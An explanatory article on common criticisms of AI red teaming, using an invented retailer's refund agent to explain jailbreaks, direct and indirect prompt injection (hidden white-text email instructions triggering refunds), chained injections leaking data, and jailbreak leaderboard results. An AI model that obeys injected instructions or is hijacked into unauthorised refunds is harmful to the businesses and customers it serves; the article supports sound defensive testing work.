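# Common mistakes in AI red teaming: testing only jailbreaks, ignoring business context and testing only once

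## What AI red teaming is and what the three criticisms say

AI red teaming is the practice of attacking or misusing an AI system, with permission, to find its failures before someone else does. A failure may be a security breach, such as giving one customer another customer's address, or output that is harmful or simply wrong. The testers can be a company's own staff, hired specialists, crowdworkers or volunteers. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines red teaming as a structured testing effort that often uses adversarial methods, a definition that allows testers to act like confused customers as well as criminals. Red teaming differs from a benchmark, which gives every model the same questions. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK communications regulator, stresses that red teamers tailor their attacks to the target and adjust them as results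 come in.

Critics have three complaints about how organisations carry out AI red teaming. Testers try only jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. They do not know the business that will use the system. And they test only once, usually before launch.

Red teaming is much older than AI. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to the Prussian army's tabletop war games, where red pieces stood for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) derives the colour from the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy in American exercises during the Cold War. The US military used the term formally as early as the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). In the 1980s the National Security Agency set up red teams to probe classified computer systems,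 and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested extending the practice to AI. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the term spread quickly and also came to mean provoking a model into saying things it shouldn't. Specialists still disagree about how much else it should cover.

### The layers of a deployed system

Most organisations that use AI rent or download a model that someone else built and put a product around it, so several parties control different parts of what the customer uses.

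An invented retailer, for example, sells household goods online and runs a customer-service agent, which is a model with tools that let it act as well as answer. The agent reads emails, looks up orders, issues refunds of up to £200 on its own and passes larger refunds to staff.

| Layer | In the invented refund agent | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A language model rented from an AI developer | The developer, which may update it on its own schedule |
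| Instructions | Text that sets the tone, the refund policy and when to involve staff | The retailer's product team |
| Retrieved data | Emails, order records, help pages | The retailer in part; for emails, anyone who can send one |
| Tools | Functions that look up an order or issue a refund | The retailer's engineers and its payment provider |
| Permissions | Access to order records; refunds up to £200 without approval | The retailer's managers |
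| Ordinary software | Login, mail server, logs, the code that joins the parts | The retailer's IT staff and their suppliers |

When an email arrives, the ordinary software assembles one long text for the model. It starts with the retailer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, followed by the email and whatever the order database returns. If the model's continuation includes text formatted as a refund command, the software executes it, adds the outcome to the text and passes everything back to the model for the next step. According to NIST, many of the security weaknesses in such applications arise because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. NIST compares the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form.

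So it matters where the retailer puts the £200 limit. An instruction in the system prompt restrains the agent only while the model follows it, whereas a check in the payment software applies whatever the model writes. A tester who reads only the agent's replies may not be able to tell which one the retailer has built. NIST mentions designing systems on the assumption that the model will produce malicious output if malicious people can reach it, which here favours the check in the payment software.

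The layers also explain the difference between two kinds of test. A model-level test sends prompts to the model through its interface, without the product around it. A system-level test attacks the whole product, which includes the model and its instructions, data, tools, permissions and ordinary software. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, recommends work in four areas in its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025). Model evaluation is only one of them, and the others are implementation, infrastructure and runtime behaviour. The developer of the retailer's model can test the model thoroughly but has no access to the retailer's inbox or refund function.

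### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Suppose a model refuses to write an insulting limerick about a named neighbour, but complies when the user asks for a scene in which a pirate recites one about the same neighbour. The second request is a jailbreak that uses role play. NIST lists this kind of role play among the familiar techniques, along with putting the request into Morse code or translating it into a less common language.

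A direct prompt injection also comes from the user, but it overrides the instructions that the application's designer wrote. For example, a customer tells the retailer's agent to ignore its earlier instructions and answer only in rhyme, and the agent complies. This is not a jailbreak, because no developer trained the model to refuse rhymes. An attack can be both, though, if the user overrides the system prompt to get forbidden output.

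In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in data that the model reads, so that the model acts for the attacker. For example, an employee of the retailer might ask the agent to summarise the morning's emails. One email contains a line of white text on a white background telling any AI that reads it to finish with the word "pineapple", and the summary does. The sender never opened a conversation with the agent, and the employee did nothing wrong. The same method could be used to trigger a £180 refund, which would lose the retailer money without the model producing any offensive text. NIST notes that the person harmed by such an attack is in many cases the system's own user, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. When the target is an agent, the attack is usually called agent hijacking, as in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from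 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### An assessment, step by step

Ofcom divides a red-team exercise into four stages: set up the team and its objectives, attack, analyse, and act on the findings. OWASP's *AI security testing* devotes more space to the work before any attack, such as understanding the system and identifying who might threaten it. Combining the two and counting repair and retesting separately gives seven steps.

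**Scope.** The client and the testers agree which version of which system to test, which layers the testers may touch and what is off limits. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* puts this first in its list of questions for planners, and includes the question of which safeguards are already in place. A contract to "test the chatbot's model" excludes the retailer's inbox from the start.

A **threat model** is a written account of who might cause harm, how, and with what result. For the refund agent, it might include a customer who wants money back for goods they have kept, a stranger who plants text in an email, and an honest customer whose muddled complaint leads the agent to refund the wrong order. Writing a threat model requires business context: what the system is for, who uses it, what data and authority it has, which rules apply, and what the consequences of a failure would be.

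**Attacks.** The cheapest method is a static test set, a fixed list of attack prompts used on every target. In an adaptive attack, the tester rewrites the attack in response to the target's behaviour or defences. The choice of tool also limits what a tester can find. *AI Red Teaming Design*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a bank, where lockpicks are essential for testing the building's security but a liability for a tester trying to talk their way past the staff. A library of jailbreak prompts is similarly limited to one job, though it may do that job very well.

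**Judging.** Somebody has to decide whether each attack worked, using a rule fixed in advance. In CAISI's trials, an agent working on a legitimate task encountered data containing a malicious one, and the attack succeeded if the agent completed the malicious task. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed under such a rule, so it depends on the rule and on how many tries each attack gets. Rules for text are harder to apply. Ofcom warns that inexperienced human reviewers may miss or misjudge harmful output, and that automated classifiers also make errors. A clear rule can still be wrong for the business. If the refund agent promises a customer £300 but never issues the payment, the test counts as a pass under a rule that covers only payments, but the retailer still has an angry customer with a written promise.

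In their report, the testers describe what they found, how to reproduce it and how serious it is. Reproducing a finding takes some care because a model may respond differently to the same input the second time. The report also needs to list what the testers did not test. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red Teaming* says that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none. A reader who sees no finding about emails therefore needs to know whether the testers sent any.

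**Repair.** The retailer cannot retrain a model it rents, but it can reword the system prompt, filter incoming emails, move the refund limit into the payment software or take the refund tool away. Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix has not caused a new problem. They argue that red teaming without these steps is only for show.

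**Retesting** begins after a repair, when testers repeat the attacks that worked to see whether the repair stops them. After later changes, they run a regression test, which repeats earlier tests to see whether old failures have returned. A one-off assessment happens once, usually before launch, with no plan to repeat it after changes.

### The three criticisms

Each criticism contains two claims, one about what organisations do and one about what they miss as a result. Either claim could be wrong. The short versions that circulate, such as "you're only testing jailbreaks", are too vague to check.

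OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*, a buyers' guide, supports the complaint about jailbreaks by contrasting meaningful testing with superficial "jailbreak-only" offerings. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, a trade-press account of the guide, gives two of its warning signs: vendors who pass off stock jailbreak libraries as original work, and vendors who examine a model's output but never its tool calls. The criticism makes three testable claims about an assessment: every attack is a user's attempt to get past the model's refusals, the system under test also reads outside data or acts through tools, and the assessment therefore misses serious failures. An attack log that includes a doctored email would refute the first claim. The third would be false if resistance to jailbreaks were a good predictor of resistance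 to everything else, including the unauthorised tool use and poisoned memory that OWASP lists among the threats to agents. The criticism does not apply to someone who sets out to test a bare model's refusals and reports the result as such. Where the fault is real, it starts in the scope or the threat model and is easiest to see in the list of attacks.

On business context, Gillespie and colleagues observe that employees who red-team for their own company may have little training in languages, law, ethics or the societies their users live in. Their essay draws on their earlier work and isn't presented as an empirical study, so it supports the concern but doesn't measure it. The guide that Help Net Security describes takes the buyer's perspective and counts it in a vendor's favour when reports map technical failures to business impact. The criticism can be tested as a claim that testers who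 lack business context miss or misgrade failures that informed testers would catch, given the same system and the same time. A comparison of two such teams could show no difference, and for some failures it probably would, since a tester doesn't need to know the retailer to see that its agent has leaked a password. But a tester who doesn't know about the £200 refund limit has no reason to try two refunds of £150 on one £300 order, and might not recognise the result as a failure if it happened by accident. Missing context therefore weakens the threat model first, and later the testers' judgements of outcomes and the severity ratings in their report.

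Testing only once is a mistake when an organisation keeps relying on the result after the model or its tools have changed, without repeating the tests that the change could affect. If the retailer later raises the agent's limit to £500, or its supplier replaces the model, the original report no longer describes the system in use. A single test is enough for a system that runs for a week and then shuts down. NIST explains that an evaluation measures vulnerability at a particular moment, and that the result may change when attackers develop new methods, when the developer adds training data or when the model becomes more capable. Attackers can develop new methods even while the retailer's own system stays the same. A record of retests that keep producing the same results would count against the criticism, because further retests would cost money and find nothing new. The omission shows up at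 the retest step, but it often results from a decision made during scoping, when somebody budgeted for a single engagement.

An organisation can fix one of these mistakes and still make the others. If the retailer reran the same jailbreak list every night, its results would stay current, but it would still not have tested how the agent handles a hostile email.

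## Five views of what a red team is for

Whether a nightly run of jailbreak prompts is a mistake depends on what the retailer wants from it. People who write about AI red teaming disagree about its purpose. Five views recur, and many people hold several of them at once: a red team should test the model; it should test the whole system; it should examine the organisation and the people its AI affects; it should retest continuously; and readers should distrust the label "red teaming" until somebody says what it covers.

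### Test the model

Many products run on the same model, so a weakness in the model can turn up in all of them. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) adds that jailbreaks work through ordinary language and don't depend on a bug in one company's code, so they apply to a wide range of deployed systems. A developer also cannot know every use of its model. The developer of the retailer's model doesn't know about the £200 limit, but it can check whether the model will help somebody plan a violent crime, which would be equally unacceptable in a shop or a school.

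Model-level tests also allow comparison. Maple and colleagues, working for the industry consortium MLCommons, gave eight freely downloadable models the same 264 hazardous requests, first plainly and then wrapped in known jailbreaks. The same automated judges scored both sets of answers. The measure of interest is the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of acceptable answers to plain requests − share of acceptable answers under attack

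On average, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% under attack. Comparing the two rates separates a model that answers unsafely anyway from one that does so only when attacked. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists purchasers and standards organisations, as well as developers, among those who can use such results.

Comparing models can expose a danger that a company would miss by testing only its own. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested flagship models from four developers in July 2026 for the research organisation FAR.AI. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five dangerous areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Out of 1,000 random combinations of known tricks, they found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an estimated $58 each,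 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an estimated $278 each. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A terrorist refused by one model could therefore switch to a weaker one. Experts who chose the combinations found many more (385 out of 500 for Grok and 231 out of 500 for Gemini), but mostly in the areas where random search had already succeeded. This supports cheap automated testing, at least for locating a model's weak spots.

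According to *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025), organisations try thousands of jailbreaks on a model before deployment and use the results to decide whether it is ready for the public. The organisers of DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, give another reason to focus on models. They suspect that AI companies prefer to talk about whole systems because they want to keep secret how they train models to resist attack.

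Maple and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only single-exchange conversations and no systems that use tools, so their results don't cover anything like the refund agent. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they left out adaptive attacks. They say that a model that fails their minimum standard lacks state-of-the-art security, but that passing does not guarantee that a model is secure. Both teams mainly use known techniques, which some people would call benchmarking rather than red teaming.

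### Test the whole system

In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) from Microsoft's AI Red Team argue that benchmarks measure harms that are already defined, whereas a red team can look for new harms and for those specific to one product. They also observe that real attackers rarely use sophisticated mathematics, relying instead on simple tricks and combining weaknesses in different parts of a system. The team did this itself when it chained several prompt injections to extract private user data.

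Testing only the model can therefore overstate or understate the product's risk. A jailbreak that makes the retailer's model write a £5,000 refund command achieves nothing if the payment software rejects it. But a model that refuses every jailbreak can't protect the order records if an outdated mail server lets an outsider read them. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that findings about the model may not carry over to the product, and that testers who ignore databases, filters and other ordinary components will probably miss important flaws.

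Bullwinkel and colleagues start with possible damage and work backwards to the ways of causing it. The same model poses more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write stories. A model's capabilities also affect which attacks are worth testing. If a small model cannot read base64, a way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols, testing it with attacks written in base64 wastes time. Bullwinkel and colleagues also think it is probably worse when an innocent user stumbles on harmful output than when an attacker extracts the same output on purpose.

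Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) go further in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, proposing that AI red teaming become a branch of cybersecurity red teaming. They argue that a red team's defining job is to imitate adversaries, who don't care whether the weakest point is a model or a login page. Parts that are safe on their own can become vulnerable in combination. The right controls, such as a refund limit in the payment software, can also make a secure system out of insecure parts.

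Sinha and colleagues cite an earlier literature review to support their complaint about the present division. None of the 99 papers it covered on AI red teams reported scanning a system or attacking its ordinary software, and none of the 69 on cyber red teams described an attack on an AI component. The split is striking, though published papers may be a poor guide to what commercial testers do.

Sinha and colleagues argue that even if AI and other software differ in kind, attackers still take the easiest route through both. They are replying to people who think AI is so different that it needs its own testing rules and its own bodies for handling reports of flaws, and that forcing it into cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure while the technology is changing quickly. They concede that cyber teams would need new skills, because many flaws in models have no known fix and some harms,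 such as those to a user's mental health, call for advice from psychologists. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft concede that benchmarks make models easy to compare and that red teaming takes much more human effort, but they regard the two as complementary.

### Examine the organisation and the people affected

Majumdar and colleagues think most testing starts too late. They say red teams existed to challenge a plan's assumptions before anyone approved it, and that AI companies have lost that purpose by attacking systems they have already built. They want managers, lawyers, ethicists and subject specialists to work with the engineers and ask what the organisation has done, or failed to do, that could make the system fail in real conditions.

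They divide the work into two levels. Micro-level red teaming looks for the limits and risks of the model. Macro-level red teaming covers the whole system through seven stages of its life. For the refund agent, the macro-level questions might look like this:

| Stage | What the red team challenges | A question for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Whether the problem needs AI | Would a web form handle most refunds? |
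| Design | How people may game the system or trust it too much | Will staff approve whatever the agent passes to them? |
| Data | Whom the data leaves out, and who could tamper with it | Do the sample complaints include any in poor English? |
| Development | Which outside software the product relies on | Who checks updates to the code that reads emails? |
| Deployment | How the system copes with real use and failed updates | Can staff restore last week's version on a busy day? |
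| Maintenance | Whether anyone would notice a gradual decline | Who would see that wrongful refusals are rising? |
| Retirement | What remains after the system closes | Who deletes the stored emails? |

Several of these questions involve no attacker. If the agent wrongly refuses customers who write in poor English, those customers lose money, and neither a list of jailbreaks nor a search for doctored emails would reveal the problem. Majumdar and colleagues also want red teams to consider slower effects, such as changes in how people behave after using a system for a long time.

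Majumdar and colleagues add six recommendations for connecting the two levels:

- study how parts of a system interact, and not just the parts
- combine red teaming with other kinds of testing
- set up shared channels for reporting flaws
- pass findings from each level to the other
- write threat models for risks that arise only from interactions
- watch for gradual changes in behaviour

They accept that this takes difficult coordination between departments, that lessons from cybersecurity may not transfer to systems as unpredictable as AI, and that tools for much of the work don't exist yet. They also don't expect an organisation to fix every risk a red team finds.

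Their case rests on history, systems theory and examples from other fields. They don't report a trial in which a macro-level team found more than a conventional one, so the proposal is more useful for deciding what to examine than as evidence that the approach gets better results. It is also very broad. A retailer might reasonably ask why a red team should review the decision to use a web form when ordinary project planning ought to cover it.

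### Retest continuously

Advocates of continuous testing argue that the system being tested will soon change. *The 3Cs of AI Red Teaming* (2025), from the security company Palo Alto Networks, says that every round of fine-tuning, which is extra training on chosen examples, changes how secure the resulting application is. A small edit to the system prompt or a filter can have a disproportionate effect, and in an agent the deviations multiply across connected parts. The company therefore recommends a security test after every deployed change, alongside the tests developers already run to check that their software works.

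People with no testing product to sell also support the claim about fine-tuning. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) cites experiments in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples broke a model's safety training, and even harmless examples weakened it.

Attackers change as well. Sven Cattell, who helps organise DEF CON's AI Village, argues in the conference's first almanack that language models will always have exploitable flaws, so defenders should aim to make each break-in expensive and short-lived. A break-in is short-lived only if somebody notices it and repairs the weakness. Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025) reported the accompanying argument that one-off exercises are not enough because AI vulnerabilities emerge unpredictably. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, partly because a repair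 can create a new weakness.

Many of the most vocal advocates sell this kind of testing. Palo Alto Networks' article promotes its own product, and the three Cs in its title (comprehensive, contextual and continuous) turn the three common criticisms of red teaming into selling points. Cisco, another security vendor, suggests in *Proprietary Problems* (2026) publishing attack success rates with every model release and holding back deployments when important results get worse. Bozdemir of HackerOne, which also sells security testing, reported in *DEF CON 33* that speakers at that conference emphasised continuous evaluation.

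A company that sells repeated tests benefits from saying that old results go out of date quickly. That is a good reason to look for evidence from other sources, but it doesn't make the claim false. People can also accept the claim without buying repeated tests. Cattell wants disclosure programmes through which outsiders report flaws, and DEF CON's organisers want the industry to track those flaws together, as it already does for ordinary software.

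Palo Alto Networks admits that assessments cause friction for developers. Automation reduces the labour, but CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) says that an automated framework cannot determine which failures its users should look for. Somebody still has to decide that, and to reconsider it when the business changes.

### Doubt the label

"AI red teaming" may not refer to a single practice. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Michael Feffer and four colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, investigated this. The team examined six publicly reported exercises, including work on GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. They sorted 104 research papers by the risks they studied and the methods they used, and read public comments that companies, academics and others had sent to NIST.

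The six exercises differed in almost every respect. Some organisations ran a single round, while others used early results to decide where to look next. Crowdworkers and conference attendees had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two exercises ran for six or seven months before the model's release. Testers with little time sometimes kept producing whichever harm was easiest. The aim was often no more specific than finding "harmful" behaviour. Organisations published specific examples of what testers had found in only three cases, and none of the six exercises led an organisation to withhold its model.

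The papers were similarly varied. Feffer and colleagues separated risks that people disagree about, such as whether a passage counts as hate speech, from risks that nearly everyone recognises, such as leaking private information. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with disputed risks and 19 only with agreed ones. The team thought this imbalance drew attention away from failures that are unacceptable in any setting. But the search terms included "jailbreak", which probably skewed the sample towards disputed risks.

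Feffer and colleagues conclude that offering red teaming as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater", visible precautions that reassure people without protecting them. But they say red teaming revealed harmful behaviour in all six of their cases that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They acknowledge that companies may do good work in private, and that the six cases don't represent the whole industry.

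Feffer and colleagues offer a list of questions for planners as a remedy. Before the exercise, planners should ask, among other things, why the team chose one vulnerability over others, how much risk is acceptable and what would count as success. During it, they should ask whether the testers' time, computing power and access resemble a real adversary's. Afterwards, they should ask what the exercise cost, who will see the report, who must make the repairs and how anyone will know whether the repairs work. Feffer and colleagues call the list a starting point and leave its evaluation to later research. Even so, a retailer could already put these questions to a vendor and might learn, for example, that the planned test consists of two people sending jailbreaks to the model for three days.

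Later writers drew different conclusions from the criticism. Three of the review's authors, Sinha, Feffer and Hoda Heidari, were among those who proposed merging AI red teaming with cybersecurity, where testers and clients agree on written rules of engagement before an attack begins. Those rules set the scope, the threat model and the reporting duties, which are much of what the review had found missing.

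Spelda and Stritecky are more pessimistic. They accept the comparison with theatre and argue that testing alone cannot deliver the safety guarantees that governments ask for. The number of possible paths through even a simple program grows exponentially, so 30 independent yes-or-no choices produce over a billion combinations. Testers can try only a sample, and any claim about the rest depends on assumptions about where the errors lie. Language models have the same problem because they accept almost any text. Spelda and Stritecky suggest greater use of small models built for narrow tasks, which would give testers less to cover and make it easier to involve the people affected, though they concede that even a small model is difficult to test.

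DEF CON's organisers set out their doubts in a section of the almanack titled "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit", where Cattell argues that outsiders cannot properly red-team a model when nobody has documented what it is supposed to do. The conference's 2024 contest was designed to address this. A behaviour counted as a flaw only if it significantly violated the model's documentation, and participants had to show that their input was statistically likely to produce it. Nearly 500 people took part, and the organisers paid 48 of them a total of $7,850. CSET approved of the added rigour, but its researchers also found that people at the conference mostly used "AI red teaming" to mean sending adversarial prompts to a language model, so this narrow meaning may be becoming standard.

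### Where the views fit together

Most of these positions are compatible. MLCommons described an earlier version of its jailbreak benchmark as a tool for continuous monitoring rather than a final score, and Timm and colleagues plan to update their leaderboard as new models appear. Majumdar and colleagues say that model-level findings should inform the wider assessment, and vice versa. The sceptics' questions can improve any of these exercises. A retailer could use a leaderboard to choose a model, attack its own agent's inbox, consult the staff who handle complaints, and repeat the relevant tests after each change.

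Some of these views do conflict. Majumdar and colleagues favour coordination centres for reports of AI flaws, while Sinha and colleagues oppose separate institutions for AI and want to extend existing cybersecurity ones. Comparison and discovery also conflict, because testers have to give every model the same attacks to compare them fairly, but have to follow whatever looks promising in one system to find an unknown weakness. CSET says that prompt-based testing and cyber red teaming assess different things and cannot replace each other. One team could do both, as Sinha and colleagues propose, but it would still have to pay for two kinds of test.

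### The questions that divide them

The remaining disagreements depend largely on evidence about whether resistance to jailbreaks predicts how a whole product behaves under attack. If it did, the retailer could rely heavily on its supplier's results. If it doesn't, a leaderboard can help the retailer choose a model, but most of the testing remains to be done. Either way, results such as a count of 63 universal jailbreaks need interpretation, because they depend on which attacks the testers tried and what they counted as success.

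Microsoft's team and Majumdar and colleagues both believe that context helps testers find failures they would otherwise miss. Neither paper measures how many, or identifies which failures a competent tester without that context would still find. It is also unclear how long a result stays useful. Palo Alto Networks would retest after every deployed change, but a retailer may question whether correcting a spelling mistake in its system prompt requires a retest.

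A limited budget makes all of these questions harder to avoid. Suppose the retailer can afford ten days of testing a year. It has to decide how many to spend on jailbreaks, how many on the inbox and the refund function, and how many to reserve for retesting after its supplier replaces the model.

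## How common these practices are

Critics usually call all three practices common, but they rarely give figures. *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work*, a 2025 article from the market-research firm Forrester, warns that "prompt bombing" a model isn't a strategy and advises companies to match the threat model to the application and to test both before and after a system is finished. It gives no figures for how many companies don't follow this advice.

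No one appears to have published the data needed to measure how common these practices are, so the evidence is indirect. The data would have to cover a representative sample of deployed AI systems and record, for each one, what the testers attacked, what they knew about the business and whether they tested again after a change.

### The people who write the attack prompts

The most detailed evidence comes from Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 22 people for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*. To find people who had published or studied sets of attack prompts, they began by searching Hugging Face and Papers with Code for "red teaming". After removing duplicates and work on images, mathematics, code or security exploits, they had 107 candidates. They ranked these by downloads, citations and similar signs of popularity, and invited 76, starting with the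 most popular. Of the 22 who accepted, 12 had created their own datasets and ten had reused other people's. This split doesn't show how common reuse is, because the team sampled evenly from the two groups.

Twenty of the 22 thought of red teaming as a search. One said the search space was every possible combination of text, which is far too large to cover, so the problem was to find successful attacks efficiently. People with this view judged their work by attack success rate, how much of the space they had covered and how much their prompts differed from one another. The other two thought of red teaming as detecting bad output, such as hate speech or self-contradiction.

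Nineteen participants worked on single-turn prompts, where the tester sends one message and judges one reply. Only three studied longer conversations, although one of them had found that a model may refuse a direct request to explain bomb-making but comply after several exchanges that conceal the purpose.

Participants overlooked context at several points. They wrote scenarios that could apply to any product, and chose datasets for their size, availability or acceptance among other researchers. They scored the results with general measures that don't account for a product's purpose or users. People who reused a dataset also inherited its categories of harm. One participant who sampled from an existing set favoured requests for illegal advice over fake celebrity news, because illegal advice seemed more serious and clear-cut. None of the 22 participants had worked on red teaming with experts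 from outside computer science, though one remarked that only a professional could judge whether a model's instructions for making poison gas were accurate. There were exceptions, such as another participant who said the first step was to establish what the application did, and gave an insurance company's customer agent as an example.

These results don't transfer easily to companies. Fifteen of the participants were PhD students, and only three of the 16 people invited from industry took part. The researchers excluded security exploits, which left out many of the people most likely to attack tools, logins and databases. The finding that 19 of 22 participants send only single prompts may therefore not hold for corporate testers. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also say practitioners "often" neglect context but don't count how many did, and a doctoral student comparing two attack methods usually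 has no client whose business they could study. The study is better evidence of how popular test data is created, which matters to any company that downloads it.

### Red teamers at work

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) came closer to corporate practice by interviewing 17 people in China, recruited through social networks and referrals from other participants. Of the 15 in the main round, six worked on tech companies' internal teams and two at outside red-teaming firms. The rest were university researchers or worked on government projects. More than half had less than a year's experience.

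Some of their accounts fit the complaint about narrow testing. A tester at a social media company checked a comment-writing bot against a fixed list of keywords, and an outside expert working on a government chatbot received four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to make the bot repeat them. But a tester at an outside firm got into the back end of a weather-forecasting product and paused its sensors, and a team working on a virtual try-on app flooded it with requests and tested it on weak networks. Ren and colleagues excluded people whose tests did not concern harm to users, including two who worked on AI for textile factories, so their study may underrepresent this kind of work.

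Few participants drew on research about users. When interviewers asked whom they were trying to protect, participants named broad groups, such as teenagers or people who are quick to believe others. One company, however, had brought in psychologists to help with a therapy product.

Eleven participants said that red teaming started after developers had built the software, and four said it started just before release. Starting late doesn't mean testing only once, since a team could start the day before launch and test again every month. Ren and colleagues don't report how many teams tested again, and the six public exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed are too few to show how common testing only once is.

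### What the surveys measure

Surveys reach more organisations than interviews do, but most cover something broader than red teaming. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) has the closest thing to a figure for one-off testing, and AB magazine describes its sample. Three more surveys come from vendors. THE Journal's *Education's AI Safety Blind Spot* (2026) reported one by Kiteworks, and IT Brief New Zealand's *HackerOne warns of widening AI security & testing gap* (2026) reported another. ITPro's *Red teaming comes to the fore as devs tackle AI application flaws* and Data Centre Solutions' *Over 70% of global organisations are developing AI applications* both reported the third, by Applause.

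| Survey | Sponsor | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, 2026 | Non-profit | 804 executives, academics, and civil-society and public-sector figures in 92 countries | 40% review the security of AI tools periodically, 24% assess it once, about a third have no process |
| Kiteworks, in THE Journal | Vendor of data-security software | 225 security, IT and risk leaders in ten industries | 6% of education organisations have red-teamed AI |
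| HackerOne, in IT Brief New Zealand | Vendor of security testing | Over 300 security leaders | 89% of organisations lack comprehensive testing for AI systems |
| Applause, in Data Centre Solutions | Vendor of software testing | Developers and quality-assurance staff | 33% use red-team testing |

The Forum asked whether organisations had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them". A company that only sends each supplier a questionnaire, and never tests the tools by attacking them, could truthfully say yes. "Periodic" is also ambiguous, because it could mean an annual review, which may miss a change of model between reviews. Taken at face value, the figures mean that three in eight of the organisations with a process assess a tool only once, and that more organisations have no process than assess once. The figures also go out of date quickly, as the share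 with a process rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% a year later.

The vendors' figures are weaker. THE Journal reported in its headline that only 6% of student-facing systems are tested, but the survey counted organisations. If the 225 respondents were spread evenly over ten industries, about 22 worked in education, and 6% of them is roughly one person. HackerOne's 89% depends on what "comprehensive" means, since a company that tests its chatbot every week but has never tested its agent might well count as lacking comprehensive testing. ITPro reported Applause's 33% as a share of organisations, while Data Centre Solutions reported it as a share of developers and quality-assurance professionals. If the second version is right, several respondents might work for the same company, or a respondent might not know that another department runs a red team.

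The official *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26* found that 31% of UK businesses use AI, are adopting it or are considering it, and that 24% of those have security measures for its risks. The 31% includes businesses still considering AI, some of which have nothing to protect yet. Intertek, a company that sells testing, quotes a finding that only 13% of businesses carry out penetration testing, which means authorised attempts to break into a system. Even one red-team exercise would therefore be unusual for an ordinary business.

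None of these figures covers which attacks testers tried or what they knew about the business, so there is no sound figure for jailbreak-only testing or for testing without business context. The Forum's 24% does cover one-off testing, but for security assessment in general.

### What suppliers sell and developers disclose

For the UK technology ministry (DSIT)'s *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), consultants surveyed 50 AI security suppliers between November 2025 and January 2026. Suppliers mentioned penetration testing more than any other service, and it often included attacks on a model's behaviour. They mentioned no single post-launch service more than a handful of times. On average, suppliers rated their clients' interest in secure development at 7.2 out of 10, against 6.2 for deployment, maintenance and retirement combined. The gap is modest and the sample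 isn't statistically representative, but the result is consistent with the complaint that attention fades after launch.

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined what the developers of 30 prominent agents disclose publicly. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four had a system card (a developer's published account of a model or product and its safety tests) that covered the agent itself and not just the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. This is the best available count relevant to model-level and system-level testing, but it measures what developers disclose rather than what they test. HubSpot, for example, says that an outside firm penetration-tested its Breeze agents, but it hasn't published the method or results. Other companies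 may test and disclose nothing. Staufer and colleagues invited all the developers to correct their entries, but only four sent substantive comments.

### Why the practices persist

Testers have described some of the causes themselves, while others are inferences from what each kind of test requires.

Public prompt sets are free and can be run on almost any model. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues report that some researchers reuse them because they had few alternatives when they began, and others because they wanted a fair comparison with earlier papers. It is reasonable to infer that companies reuse them for similar reasons. A vendor with a ready-made list could start testing the invented retailer's model right away, but to attack the refund function it would need test accounts, dummy orders and a separate inbox for hostile emails.

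Forrester says that infrastructure and the connections between programs often go untested because of cost, and quotes prices from $25,000 for basic automated testing to $200,000 for a full assessment. DSIT's survey complicates this explanation. Suppliers said that 35% of their AI security services were free to the client and 37% cost £50,000 a year or more, but those services include much besides red teaming.

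Regulation can also narrow a test. The government chatbot's list of sensitive terms came from government agencies and firms that monitor the internet, and testers had little reason to look beyond it. An engineer at an e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that the company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry, because regulators would notice only the least compliant one.

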